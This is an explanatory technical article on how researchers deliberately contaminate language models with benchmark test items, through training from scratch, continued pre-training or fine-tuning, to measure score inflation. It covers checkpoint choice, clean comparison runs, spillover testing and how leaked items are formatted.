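# Simulating benchmark contamination by continued pre-training: how controlled exposure experiments are designed

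## Why researchers contaminate models on purpose

Benchmark contamination, or leakage, is the presence of test items, or close versions of them, in a language model's training data. A contaminated model can answer a question correctly because it trained on the answer, and its score then overstates its ability. It can be very hard to tell from outside how large the overstatement is, so some researchers contaminate models deliberately. They add test questions to a model's training data a known number of times and compare the resulting model with one that never trained on those questions. They often do this by continued pre-training, which means resuming an existing model's training on a large mixture of text.

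### Benchmarks, pre-training and leaks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People care about the score because they take it to measure something broader. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses GSM8K as an example. The task is to solve grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon they represent is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A model that has memorized the answers to GSM8K still produces exact matches, but they are now little evidence of reasoning.

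A language model consists of a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, which turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pre-training sets the parameters. The computer takes a batch of text, measures how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and computes the gradient, which shows how to shift every parameter so that those tokens become more probable. It then shifts them a little. In simplified form, with θ for the parameters, η for the learning rate and L for the loss (the average negative log-probability of the true next tokens), one gradient step is

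θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Developers usually raise the learning rate briefly at the start and lower it over the rest of the run. They periodically save the parameters as a checkpoint, from which training can resume.

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models for 155,000 steps, each on a batch of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens. That is about 2.1 million tokens per step and 325 billion in total. A 100-token test question that appears once in such a run makes up about one part in 21,000 of a single step, so it isn't obvious that it should matter at all.

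Test items get into training text because benchmark makers put them online, where crawlers collect them, as Wei, Godbole and colleagues note in *Hubble* (2025). Test material can also get in through the sources a benchmark draws on. About four in ten of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reuse material from older benchmarks or human exams. OpenAI assembled GPT-3's training data before PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, came out, but the data already included some of the web pages PIQA's writers had worked from, according to the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes text contamination, where only an item's input text leaks, from ground-truth contamination, where the prompt and the answer leak with it.

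Developers try to filter test items out of training data, typically by searching for long runs of shared words. These searches miss paraphrases, and the filters sometimes fail. A bug left some of the overlaps OpenAI had found in GPT-3's data, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Test items still get into training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues gave four public base models (models that have had pre-training but no later tuning) a few solved examples and a test question, then had them continue generating text past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced other items from the same test sets, word for word. Over many such prompts, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, including the reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

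### Why released models do not settle the matter

Researchers would like to measure directly how much a leak raised the scores of models like these. The most obvious obstacle is that developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders must infer a leak from a model's behaviour. Qin and colleagues show that this can work very well in flagrant cases. But even when researchers know that an item leaked, they still don't know how the model would have scored without the leak.

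They correct for leakage with an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every leaked item wrong and leaves the number of items unchanged. This lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and its HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66. Since ERNIE had solved every HumanEval problem, 3.66% is the share it did not recite, and is not a measure of how many of the others it could have solved unaided. The score is defensible as a penalty for leakage, but as an estimate of ability it implausibly assumes that the model would have failed every leaked item.

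Even with access to the training data, researchers cannot tell from text overlap alone what a model learned. OpenAI's check of GPT-3 flagged any item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, which included more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks. When the researchers looked at the matches, they found the source passages in the data but never the questions with their answers. Much of LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, did leak into the training data, but GPT-3's score on the clean items was within 0.5% of its score on the whole set. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports high overlap and a high estimated gain from contamination for PIQA and HellaSwag. For SQuAD and MATH, it reports high overlap at low detection thresholds but no gain.

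Leaked and clean items may also differ in difficulty. The standard analysis compares a model's scores on the two groups, but nobody assigned items to them at random. GPT-3 scored three percentage points lower on the clean part of PIQA than on the whole benchmark. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, which casts doubt on memorisation as the cause. OpenAI's researchers suspected that items which writers had copied from web pages were simply easier, but conceded that they could not prove it.

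Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) refined this approach in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. They define the estimated performance gain as the difference between the score on the full benchmark and the score on its clean part, and they prefer the overlap measures that make this difference large. This is a sensible way to discard overlap measures that detect nothing relevant, but it is less reliable for judging the size of the effect, because a measure that happened to separate easy items from hard ones would also produce a large difference. Singh and colleagues themselves describe such after-the-fact analyses as correlational.

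### The causal question

The missing counterfactual is the score this same model would have received if the items had not been in its training data. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026; a different Singh) frames the question as "How much did exposure change the score?" and treats exposure the way a medical trial treats a drug.

A little notation shows what goes wrong without the counterfactual. Let S₁ be the accuracy of the model as it is, and S₀ the accuracy of the same model trained without the leak. Let A be the leaked items and B the others. Then

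S₁(A) − S₁(B) = [S₁(A) − S₀(A)] + [S₀(A) − S₁(B)]

An analyst of a released model can observe only the left side. The first bracket is the score inflation on the leaked items, which is the quantity of interest. The second is the gap that would exist without the leak because the two groups differ in difficulty (assuming that the leak does not affect the model's answers on B). PIQA's three points could belong to either bracket. The analyst cannot tell which, because that would require S₀(A), the score of an uncontaminated version of the model, which does not exist.

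An experimenter can measure S₀(A) directly by continuing pre-training from one checkpoint in two otherwise identical runs, only one of which includes the leaked items, and scoring the clean run. Alternatively, and in many studies additionally, the experimenter can randomly choose which items to leak and which to hold out, so that the second bracket is zero on average.

### Three ways to create a known leak

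Researchers have created known leaks by training from scratch, by continued pre-training and by fine-tuning on test items.

Training from scratch gives the most control, since the experimenter can search the whole corpus for test items before training starts, but it is too expensive to do often. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each number of copies of a test set, which limited them to models of at most 344 million parameters. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, reached 1.6 billion by leaking different items at different rates within one run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) extends this approach by combining many unrelated pre-training experiments in a single model. The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues go up to 8 billion parameters and 500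 billion tokens, which is large for a university project but only a thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.

Continued pre-training avoids repeating the early part of the training run. Kocyigit and colleagues trained one baseline for each of two model sizes, then branched off from its checkpoints to test 42 kinds of contamination per size. They estimate that this saved 53.6% of the total training budget. Because the branches share their starting parameters and most of their data with the baseline, the models being compared also show less random variation. Researchers who download somebody else's checkpoint save even more, but they inherit the effects of its earlier training. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes paired continuations of a public model that may already have been trained on SQuAD, the benchmark being studied, so it claims to measure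 only the incremental effect of the new exposures.

Timing is also a concern. Kocyigit and colleagues argue that leaks added to an already trained model may have more effect than leaks scattered throughout training, so studies of this kind could exaggerate the effect of contamination. Their own experiment partly addresses this, because some of its branches start 30% of the way through the run and continue to its end. "Continued pre-training" can therefore mean anything from most of a training run to a short period at the end, and how realistic it is depends heavily on which one the experimenter chose.

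Fine-tuning on test items takes the least compute and is the method used on the largest models. It also resembles an accidental leak the least, because the learning rate and batch size usually change and little or no ordinary text surrounds the items. Even so, these experiments can be very well controlled. In LeakScale, Singh invents tasks whose correct answer depends on an arbitrary association between a key and a value, which no model could have seen or worked out. He then trains pairs of adapters, small sets of extra weights, on top of models of up to 31 billion parameters. The two adapters in a pair learn the associations for different halves of the tasks, so every task has one exposed and one unexposed result. With each training record repeated 32 times, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a chance level of 25%. Singh states that this measures the effect of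 a dose given after pre-training, not the average effect of leaks from the web.

| Route | Cost | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Highest; a full run for each separate model | Highest; the experimenter can clean the whole corpus | High in form, but the models are small |
| Continued pre-training | Moderate; one checkpoint serves many runs | Good, though a public checkpoint may already contain the items | Fair to high, depending on the starting point and the surrounding text |
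| Fine-tuning on test items | Lowest | Good within the tuning stage | Low as a model of leaks in pre-training |

Continued pre-training is usually the reasonable compromise for researchers who want a model of useful size and contamination that at least resembles an accidental leak, though the resemblance may not be close enough.

### Memorising an answer and making use of it

In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) reported what was, as far as they knew, the first controlled study. They used BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next one. At the time, people pre-trained such a model on general text, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of the task.

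Magar and Schwartz combined Wikipedia text with examples from SST-5, a task of rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. Each leaked example carried its correct label, as in "I love it!" followed by a number. They used 1,000 training examples, 1,000 test examples that went into the pre-training data ("seen") and 1,000 that did not ("unseen"). After one pass over this corpus they fine-tuned the model on the same 1,000 training examples. Random assignment made the seen and unseen items comparable, and allowed two measurements:

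- *Memorisation* is the seen-minus-unseen difference in how often the pre-trained model, before any fine-tuning, fills in the correct label when the label is masked.
- *Exploitation* is the seen-minus-unseen difference in accuracy on the task itself, after fine-tuning.

The main result was that memorising leaked data does not guarantee exploitation, which is what inflates a benchmark score. With 60 million tokens of Wikipedia and 200 copies of the leaked data, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 600 million tokens and 100 copies, BERT-base still showed 15 points of memorisation but less than one point of exploitation, so it had stored some of the labels but gained almost nothing on the test.

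The training settings mattered too. Leaks in the first third of pre-training produced up to 17 points of exploitation, while leaks in the last third produced none, even though memorisation stayed fairly high. The falling learning rate partly explains this difference. When Magar and Schwartz held it constant, late leaks had more effect on both exploitation and memorisation. Very small batches, in which each example has more influence on the training step, also raised both. Kocyigit and colleagues cite this study for the view that late leaks inflate scores more, but its exploitation results suggest the opposite. Their own translation experiments support that view better.

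It is doubtful how much of this carries over to current models. BERT masks about 15% of tokens, so a model trained on 100 copies of an example predicts its label only about 15 times, whereas a next-token model predicts it every time. Current models also usually answer benchmark questions without task-specific fine-tuning, which removes one step at which a memorised label could go unused. The distinction between storing test data and benefiting from it still applies in other forms. GPT-3's training data contained 132 of the Winograd schemas (short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) in a different format from the test's, and a model may well store such text without doing better on the test.

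An appendix to the paper contains an early version of the method that later became common. Magar and Schwartz took the released BERT-base and continued its pre-training on Wikipedia mixed with leaked SST-5 data:

| Copies in the corpus | Epochs (passes over the corpus) | Exposures per item | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.07 points |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 6.87 points |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.73 points |

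They concluded that the number of times the model trains on an item matters more than the number of times the item appears in the corpus. With 1,000 items in each group, random sampling alone shifts such differences by about two points. The first figure is therefore barely distinguishable from zero and the other two are effectively equal, which fits their conclusion. The released checkpoint was also a much better model than the ones they could afford to train. After fine-tuning, it scored 45% on unseen SST-5 items, against 34% for their own BERT-base trained on 60 million tokens of Wikipedia.

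## Choosing the starting checkpoint and the uncontaminated comparison

The ideal starting checkpoint for a continued pre-training experiment has a fully documented history and does reasonably well on the benchmark, but researchers usually have to trade one against the other.

### Intermediate checkpoints and finished models

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, code and many checkpoints for its OLMo models, so outsiders can resume training partway through with the original data and settings. Bordt and colleagues did this with OLMo-1B at step 369,000 and OLMo-7B at step 300,000, adding four copies of every question in four benchmarks to the training data. The original runs had continued without these added copies, so they used them as the clean comparison and held no questions back. Although they did not have to train control models, the 7B experiment still took six weeks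 on four H100 processors.

Published training data may already contain benchmark questions. Bordt and colleagues also searched FineWeb-Edu, the web text on which they trained their smaller models, and found some questions from BoolQ, MMLU and ARC-Easy almost word for word. They left these in, so for those questions the experiment measures only the effect of the additional copies.

The other option is a finished base model, which is usually stronger. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion), partly because they could already do mathematics and write code. Small open models often can't do either well. For example, OLMo-2-1B scores only 3.4% on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, after 4 trillion tokens of training.

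Some starting ability seems necessary. Kocyigit and colleagues leaked test translations from three languages that their training data barely covered, and saw no lasting inflation even with 100 copies. But too much ability leaves a model less room to improve. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained three OLMo 2 models on synthetic mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 45.4 percentage points in the 1B model, 18.2 in the 7B, which could already solve about 80% of the problems, and 7.6 in the 13B.

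Kocyigit and Yildirim describe their starting checkpoints as clean. Outsiders can't check this, because neither Alibaba nor Google has published the training data. Such an assumption can be badly wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models and found that one reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, while the others reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%. These are newer models from other companies, so the result is not evidence against Qwen2.5 or Gemma 3. But an experiment that started from the model that reproduced 80.1% would find very little inflation on GSM8K, because most of it would already be in the baseline.

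An experimenter can run the same reproduction test on a candidate checkpoint. A high reproduction rate rules the checkpoint out for that benchmark, but a low rate is weaker evidence that the checkpoint is clean, since the test counts only complete, near-verbatim matches. It is safer to leak items that did not exist when the developers collected the training data. Wei and colleagues included two such test sets, ELLie and MUNCH, in Hubble alongside the standard benchmarks.

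### What the optimizer state holds

A checkpoint can also be incomplete. The update rule for plain gradient descent leaves out the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most language models use a version of AdamW, whose update is

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η_t λ θ_{t−1} − η_t · m_t / (√v_t + ε)

Here η_t is the learning rate at step t, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. The term m_t is a running average of recent gradients, and v_t is a running average of their squares, both corrected for the first few steps. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v_t adjusts each parameter's step size to the gradients it usually receives.

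The optimizer state consists of two numbers for every parameter, m and v. Developers of open models often save it with their intermediate checkpoints, but finished releases usually contain only the parameters. Anyone who resumes training from such a release has to start both averages at zero. On the first step, m_t equals the gradient and √v_t equals its absolute value, so their ratio is +1 or −1 for almost every parameter, and each of those parameters moves by the full learning rate whether its gradient was large or negligible.

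Raising the learning rate gradually from near zero, called a warm-up, limits the damage. Kocyigit and Yildirim used a short warm-up followed by a small constant learning rate. Bordt and Pawelczyk loaded the saved state and needed no warm-up, though they warn that replacing too much of the data at once can destabilise a run resumed this way.

The disturbance is temporary, since with common settings v averages over roughly the last 20 to 1,000 steps. Comparing against a clean run that restarts in the same way cancels out the disturbance's effect on general ability, but not its effect on the leaked items if the model trains on them during this period. Kocyigit and Yildirim inserted all their leaks within roughly the first 500 steps, and some may have fallen in the warm-up. Training on ordinary text for a few hundred steps before inserting any leaks would be more cautious.

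Nobody outside Alibaba can continue Qwen2.5's original training run, because the data order and learning-rate schedule can't be recovered. The experimenter has to choose new text and a new schedule, and both will change the model's scores whether or not the text contains benchmark data.

### Why the untouched checkpoint is a poor comparison

The cheapest experiment would score the starting checkpoint, contaminate it and score it again. Write S_start for the first score, S_cont for the second, and S_clean for the score after the same further training without the leak. Then

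S_cont − S_start = (S_cont − S_clean) + (S_clean − S_start)

Only the first bracketed term is the effect of the leak. The second is drift, the change that further training would have caused anyway, and it can be positive or negative.

In preliminary experiments, Kocyigit and Yildirim found that continued training on web text alone, even high-quality text, significantly lowered scores on mathematics and code. A five-point drop of this kind could have hidden a leak that raised the score by five points. They switched to a mixture of 14.9 billion tokens of web text, 6.5 billion of mathematics and 3.6 billion of code. This makes a large drop less likely, but so much mathematics could also raise a GSM8K score without any leak, so they needed a clean run on the same mixture for comparison.

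*Gaperon* (2025) reports a more extreme case from a suite of English and French models. To make Garlic, a deliberately contaminated model, the developers took the final checkpoint of an earlier model, Young, and trained it on 400 billion tokens that included the benchmarks' training sets, then on another 100 billion that included the test sets. The difference between Garlic and Young therefore reflects the leak, a great deal of further training, and legitimate practice on the same tasks. Isolating the leak's effect requires a comparison model that went through both stages without the test sets.

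The learning-rate schedule can change a model's performance even when training continues on the original data. Bordt and Pawelczyk ended their 210-billion-token run by lowering the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000 steps, which usually improves a model. The original OLMo-2-1B run was much longer and still had a high learning rate at that point. In a direct comparison, the benefit of the lower rate would have looked like an effect of their experiments. So they took the original checkpoint from step 90,000 and trained it on unmodified data with the same 10,000-step decay.

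Bordt and colleagues use OLMo-7B's accuracy before contamination as a reference line. This is reasonable for the first few measurements, when the model has had little further training. But they continued training for 25,000 steps, and a clean model's accuracy may also have changed over that period. At the end, accuracy on HellaSwag and PIQA was still two points above the reference line, and some of that gain could be ordinary improvement.

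### Branching from a clean baseline

Kocyigit and colleagues' checkpoint branching avoids most of these problems because they trained the baseline themselves. They worked on machine translation, with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters.

1. They assembled 325 billion tokens of training text: 60% English, 35% text in other languages, and 5% pairs of sentences with their translations.
2. They searched this text for every run of eight tokens in the test examples and extended each match in both directions as far as it would go. If the longest match covered more than 70% of an example's source sentence or its translation, they counted the example as already contaminated.
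3. They removed those examples, around 10% of the total, from the test sets and left the training text alone.
4. They trained a baseline of each size on the full text, saving checkpoints along the way.
5. For each kind of contamination, they resumed from a baseline checkpoint with all hyperparameters (settings such as the learning-rate schedule and batch size) unchanged. They replaced a few training examples with test examples, always less than 5% of a batch, and trained to the end of the run.

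Removing items from the test sets is much simpler than cleaning and rebuilding the corpus, but it changes the benchmark. The search removed 681 of 10,172 examples from WMT'23, the test set of a yearly translation competition, and 900 of 3,036 from FLORES, a benchmark that covers many less common languages. Where both the sentence and its translation were already in the training text, they tended to be stock phrases, such as an invitation to read a website's privacy policy, so the remaining examples are probably a little harder on average. This makes the absolute scores less comparable with published ones, but it doesn't bias the comparison between branch and baseline, since both are tested on the same reduced set. For Hubble, Wei and colleagues mostly removed matching documents from the corpus instead. They removed only 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total.

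The 53.6% saving in training cost follows roughly from where the branches start. A branch that starts 30% of the way through the run trains for the remaining 70%, one that starts at 60% trains for 40%, and one that starts at 90% trains for 10%. Branches with leaks spread evenly over training also start at 30%. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the average branch would train for 47.5% of a full run, a saving of 52.5%. Most of that training is for the early and evenly spread leaks, which an experimenter with a finished model cannot reproduce.

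The main weakness of the design, which Kocyigit and colleagues acknowledge, is that they could afford only one initialisation and one ordering of the data, from which every branch descends. Scores for individual language pairs also varied from one checkpoint to the next, so they base their conclusions on averages over many pairs.

### Clean runs, held-out items and other benchmarks of the same skill

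Researchers use three kinds of uncontaminated comparison, and each removes a different alternative explanation for a high score.

| Comparison | What it controls for | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A clean run with the same data order | Difficulty of the items, starting ability, drift | Random variation between runs; real learning from the leaked text |
| Randomly held-out items in the contaminated model | Drift, practice with the question format, general improvement | Chance differences between the two groups; spillover from leaked to held-out items |
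| An uncontaminated benchmark of the same skill | Real improvement in the skill | Different difficulty or scale; overlap between the benchmarks |

Comparison with a clean run is the most direct way to answer the causal question, but with only one pair of runs it is hard to tell a small effect from noise. Kocyigit and Yildirim's confidence intervals reflect the limited number of test questions but not the variation between random seeds. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma trained five contaminated runs, each with a different seed and its own clean counterpart. This was practical because their model, Pythia-160M, is tiny and each continuation lasted only 400 steps.

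Bordt and Pawelczyk estimate noise with less compute. They trained a checkpoint for 2,000 steps without any intervention, scored it every 100 steps, and treated an effect as significant only if it exceeded the full range of those scores in either direction. On mathematics problems, the larger models' accuracy fluctuated by around one point. This is a sensible minimum standard, but checkpoints from one run share most of their training, so they probably differ less than separate runs would.

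Comparing leaked items with held-out ones doesn't require a second training run, because both are scored on the same contaminated model. The two sets have to come from the same benchmark, and items have to be assigned to them at random. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes this design for testing a detector that uses a model's internal activations. For their smaller models, Bordt and colleagues pooled 44,000 questions from seven benchmarks and held out 10,000, which keeps chance differences between the two sets small.

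With fewer items, a chance difference between groups can look like contamination. Shihab and colleagues leaked material from 200 SQuAD questions and held out another 200. When they leaked only the answers, the contaminated model's average loss differed between the two groups by 0.19 standard deviations, but the gap was about the same in the clean run, which had trained on neither group. Subtracting the clean run's gap left −0.01. They attribute the false signal to baseline drift. Sampling variation could also explain much of it, since two random groups of 200 typically differ by about 0.1 standard deviations. When they leaked complete questions with their answers, the same subtraction left 1.01.

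Neither a clean run nor that subtraction shows whether a higher score reflects real improvement. Test items are often excellent training material, so a model trained on them may get better at the task. To check this, Kocyigit and colleagues also scored every model on the following year's test set, WMT'24, which they had not leaked. When the 8B model trained on 100 copies of the WMT'23 examples late in the run, its English-to-German score on WMT'23 rose from 30.95 to 47.55 BLEU (a 100-point measure of word overlap with a reference translation). Its score on WMT'24 rose from 24.01 to 26.14, so perhaps two of the nearly 17 points gained on WMT'23 were real improvement. This split is approximate because a BLEU point doesn't represent the same gain in quality at every level.

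A suitable second benchmark is often hard to find. Kocyigit and Yildirim leaked MBPP, a set of Python exercises, and used HumanEval as the control, but concede that the two differ in difficulty. For GSM8K they used GSMPlus, which matches it closely in difficulty because it consists of edited GSM8K questions. This similarity is also a weakness, because if close versions of test items count as leaked, GSMPlus had partly leaked too. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also beat the clean ones on GSMPlus. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret this as a sign of more general learning, but if GSMPlus had partly leaked, some of that lead may come from partly memorized questions.

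### Hubble's paired models

Hubble uses both a clean run and held-out items, but this takes the full compute of training from scratch. Wei and colleagues trained eight main models, one for each combination of two sizes (1B and 8B), two amounts of data (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two conditions. The "standard" models trained on the cleaned corpus, and the "perturbed" models trained on the same corpus in the same order, with added book passages, biographies and test items.

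A training sequence normally contains several documents with a separator between them. To make the insertions as unobtrusive as possible, Wei and colleagues placed each text between two documents, like an ordinary document, and trimmed the sequence back to its normal length. No sequence received more than one insertion. All copies together came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger, which is too little to affect general ability noticeably.

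Each item was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data, with fewer levels for smaller datasets. This allows two comparisons. Within a perturbed model, which was trained on the leaked items, items with 16 copies can be compared with items with none, since the two groups differ only by chance and by the leak. Between a perturbed model and its counterpart trained without the leak, scores on the same item can be compared.

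The zero-copy items also show whether leaking some questions changes a model's answers to others. The standard model trained on no test items, while the perturbed model trained on other items from the same benchmarks, so any difference between them on zero-copy items beyond random variation is spillover. Wei and colleagues found little spillover apart from small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings. The spillover was negative on WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of almost identical sentences in which a small change reverses the correct answer. A model that had memorised one sentence did worse on the other sentence in the pair than on unrelated unseen questions.

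A further check used three 1B models, each with only one category of insertion in its training data: copyrighted text, private information or test items. Each behaved like the model trained with all three, which suggests that the categories did not interfere with one another.

### Testing for spillover before the main experiment

Spillover biases any comparison that relies on unleaked items. When half a benchmark is leaked, the gap between the halves understates the leak's full effect if scores on the unleaked half also rise, and overstates it if they fall, as with WinoGrande's twins. The same bias can arise when an experimenter leaks several benchmarks in one run to save money and wants a separate result for each.

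Bordt and Pawelczyk state the condition that such a combined run has to meet. Suppose that there are n possible experiments, such as leaking n different benchmarks. Let Y_i(S) be the outcome of experiment i, say the accuracy on benchmark i, when the training run includes the set S of experiments. The experiments are independent if

Y_i({i}) =_d Y_i({i} ∪ T), for every i and every set T of the other experiments

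where =_d means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. In words, the result of leaking benchmark i must be the same whether or not any of the others leak alongside it. Medical researchers make a similar assumption when they suppose that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's recovery. Vaccines for infectious diseases violate it.

Checking every possible combination would require 2ⁿ training runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead propose continual pretraining dependence testing, which needs only n + 1 short continuations of one checkpoint. For ten common benchmarks, they took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that had trained on about 210 billion tokens. They continued its training for 100 steps with four copies of one benchmark's questions and correct answers mixed in, then scored it on all ten. They repeated this from the same checkpoint for each benchmark, and once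 with all ten leaked together. The results form a table whose entry for leaked benchmark j and scored benchmark i is

Y_i({j}) − Y_i(∅)

where ∅ stands for no leak. Entries with i = j show the direct effect of a leak, and the others show spillover.

Many of the spillovers were large. Leaking ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points, although no ARC-Challenge question had leaked. Leaking all ten benchmarks together raised scores by more, on average, than leaking each one alone. At a checkpoint from ten times later in training, the pattern was similar and the spillover was slightly stronger.

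The same test showed no significant spillover among the experiments that Bordt and Pawelczyk combined in their main run, such as those on poisoned data and invented facts. Those experiments have little in common, but popular benchmarks often cover the same things, and Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that similar questions explain the dependence between benchmarks. In the earlier study, Bordt and colleagues filtered out near-duplicate questions before choosing their held-out items and found almost no spillover. A model that scored over 97% on its leaked questions scored 42.2% on the held-out ones, compared with 41.9% for a clean model.

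How to treat the 6.2 points depends on their cause. If training on ARC-Easy taught the model some science, ARC-Challenge is a good control, and subtracting its gain from ARC-Easy's correctly removes the real improvement. If the model instead memorised questions or facts that the two benchmarks share, the subtraction removes part of the inflation the experiment is meant to measure. The dependence test can't distinguish these cases, so the experimenter has to look at the questions.

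The test is also limited as a forecast, because it measures spillover right after a short, concentrated leak, and the effect may be quite different after many billions more tokens. It also can't handle experiments that keep certain text out of the whole training run, because the checkpoint has already trained on that text. But 100 steps take very little compute, and an experimenter can use them to reject a control benchmark before starting the full pair of runs.

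## Selecting and formatting the test items to be leaked

Once the checkpoint and clean comparison are ready, the experimenter removes near-duplicate test items, randomly assigns the rest to exposure groups, decides how to format each item as text, and inserts that text between ordinary documents. Near-duplicates have to be removed first because random assignment will often put one of a pair among the leaked items and the other among the held-out items, which causes spillover.

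### Removing near-duplicates

Bordt and colleagues found overlapping questions in all the benchmarks they used. In HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a short description, two questions describe the same person kitesurfing, and one text is the other with a sentence added. PIQA has two questions about how to close a cabinet, and their answers are to push the door shut and to shut the door. Overlaps also occur between benchmarks. In an ARC-Easy question, a toy boat moves towards the shore because the waves transfer energy, and a question in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, is about what a wave transfers.

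To find near-duplicate questions, Bordt and colleagues filled in the correct answers and measured the Levenshtein distance between the texts, which is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They divided this by the length of the text and, whenever the result fell below a threshold, deleted one of the two questions at random. The filter removed about 68,000 of 122,000 questions, including 89% of Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations. Only 49 deletions were for matches between different benchmarks. Many of the deleted questions were probably not real duplicates, since some benchmarks had to be filtered very aggressively to catch all the real ones.

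Edit distance can miss a long question that gives away the answer to a short one, as the toy boat question does, because the distance between two texts is at least the difference in their lengths. The best evidence that the filter worked is therefore that the heavily contaminated model scored only 0.3 points above the clean one on the 10,000 held-out questions. Each score has a margin of error of about one point, so this comparison rules out large spillover but could easily miss spillover of half a point.

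Wei and colleagues concluded that they couldn't use ELLie, a test of understanding sentences that leave words out, to study how the number of copies matters. Many ELLie items share their first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. These items passed the duplicate check and were then randomly assigned to different groups, so a model might train 16 times on one item and never on a nearly identical one. The clean models scored close to zero on ELLie, but the contaminated models scored above 50% even on items they had never trained on.

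Instead of deleting items, an experimenter can put all the items that share a sentence or a source passage into one cluster and assign the whole cluster to a single group, as some medical trials randomise clinics rather than patients. This keeps the benchmark intact, but the results are less precise than one would expect from the number of items.

Comparing texts cannot detect every way in which test items are related. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7B Olmo 3 model on half of each of several benchmarks and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Comparing the trained half only with the held-out half would therefore have shown no inflation. On MBPP, the set of Python exercises, accuracy rose by 17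 points on the trained half and 9 on the other.

Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to each benchmark rather than a general skill. The evidence is weakest for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related benchmark from the start. The training text also included worked solutions by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the model probably learns more per item from these than from a bare answer in web text. A pre-training leak may well therefore have less effect on held-out items, but the possibility of such an effect is still a good reason to train a clean run as well as holding items out.

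### Assigning items to exposure groups

Bordt and colleagues gave every group of questions the same mix of benchmarks, with, for example, 21.8% from MMLU and 5.9% from ARC-Easy, so that no group could score higher just because it had more questions from an easy benchmark.

How large a group must be depends on the accuracy the experimenter expects. For accuracy p on n items, the 95% margin of error is about

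1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends about 3.1 percentage points either side of the estimate with 1,000 items and an accuracy near 50%, but 2.0 points with 100 items and an accuracy of 99%. Heavily leaked groups can therefore be small, because the model gets nearly everything in them right. Wei and colleagues aimed for more than 1,000 items at zero copies and at one copy, but typically used a tenth as many at 256 copies, which also limited the amount of inserted text. Bordt and colleagues did not test single copies because the effect in preliminary runs was often only one or two points, and their groups were too small to measure it reliably.

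Clean models must also score low enough on the items that a leak can raise the score noticeably. Clean Hubble models already get more than 96% on MUNCH, which tests whether a model can tell an apt use of a metaphor from an inapt one, so a leak can add very little. *FictionalQA* (2025) avoids this problem by using fictional facts, much like the invented associations in LeakScale. But invented facts mainly test recall, and leaking a reasoning benchmark may have different effects.

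### What each form of leak can teach

A benchmark item can leak as a question alone, as a question with its answer, in the exact prompt that the evaluation uses, as separated halves, or in different words. The training loss indicates what to expect from each. For a question q followed by its answer a, the loss is

L(q, a) = −log p(q) − log p(a | q)

where p(q) is the probability the model gives to the text of the question, and p(a | q) is the probability it gives to the answer once it has read the question. The benchmark score depends on p(a | q). Training on the question alone lowers only the first term. It may make the model more familiar with the subject and vocabulary, but it contains no information about which answer is right, unless the question itself gives that away.

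| Form | What training makes more probable | A plausible accidental route |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The text of the question | An exam paper without its answer key |
| Question with answer | The right answer after the question | A web page with solved exercises |
| Exact evaluation prompt | The right answer in the format of the test | Evaluation code or logs in a public repository |
| Separated halves | Each half on its own | Questions and answers in separate files |
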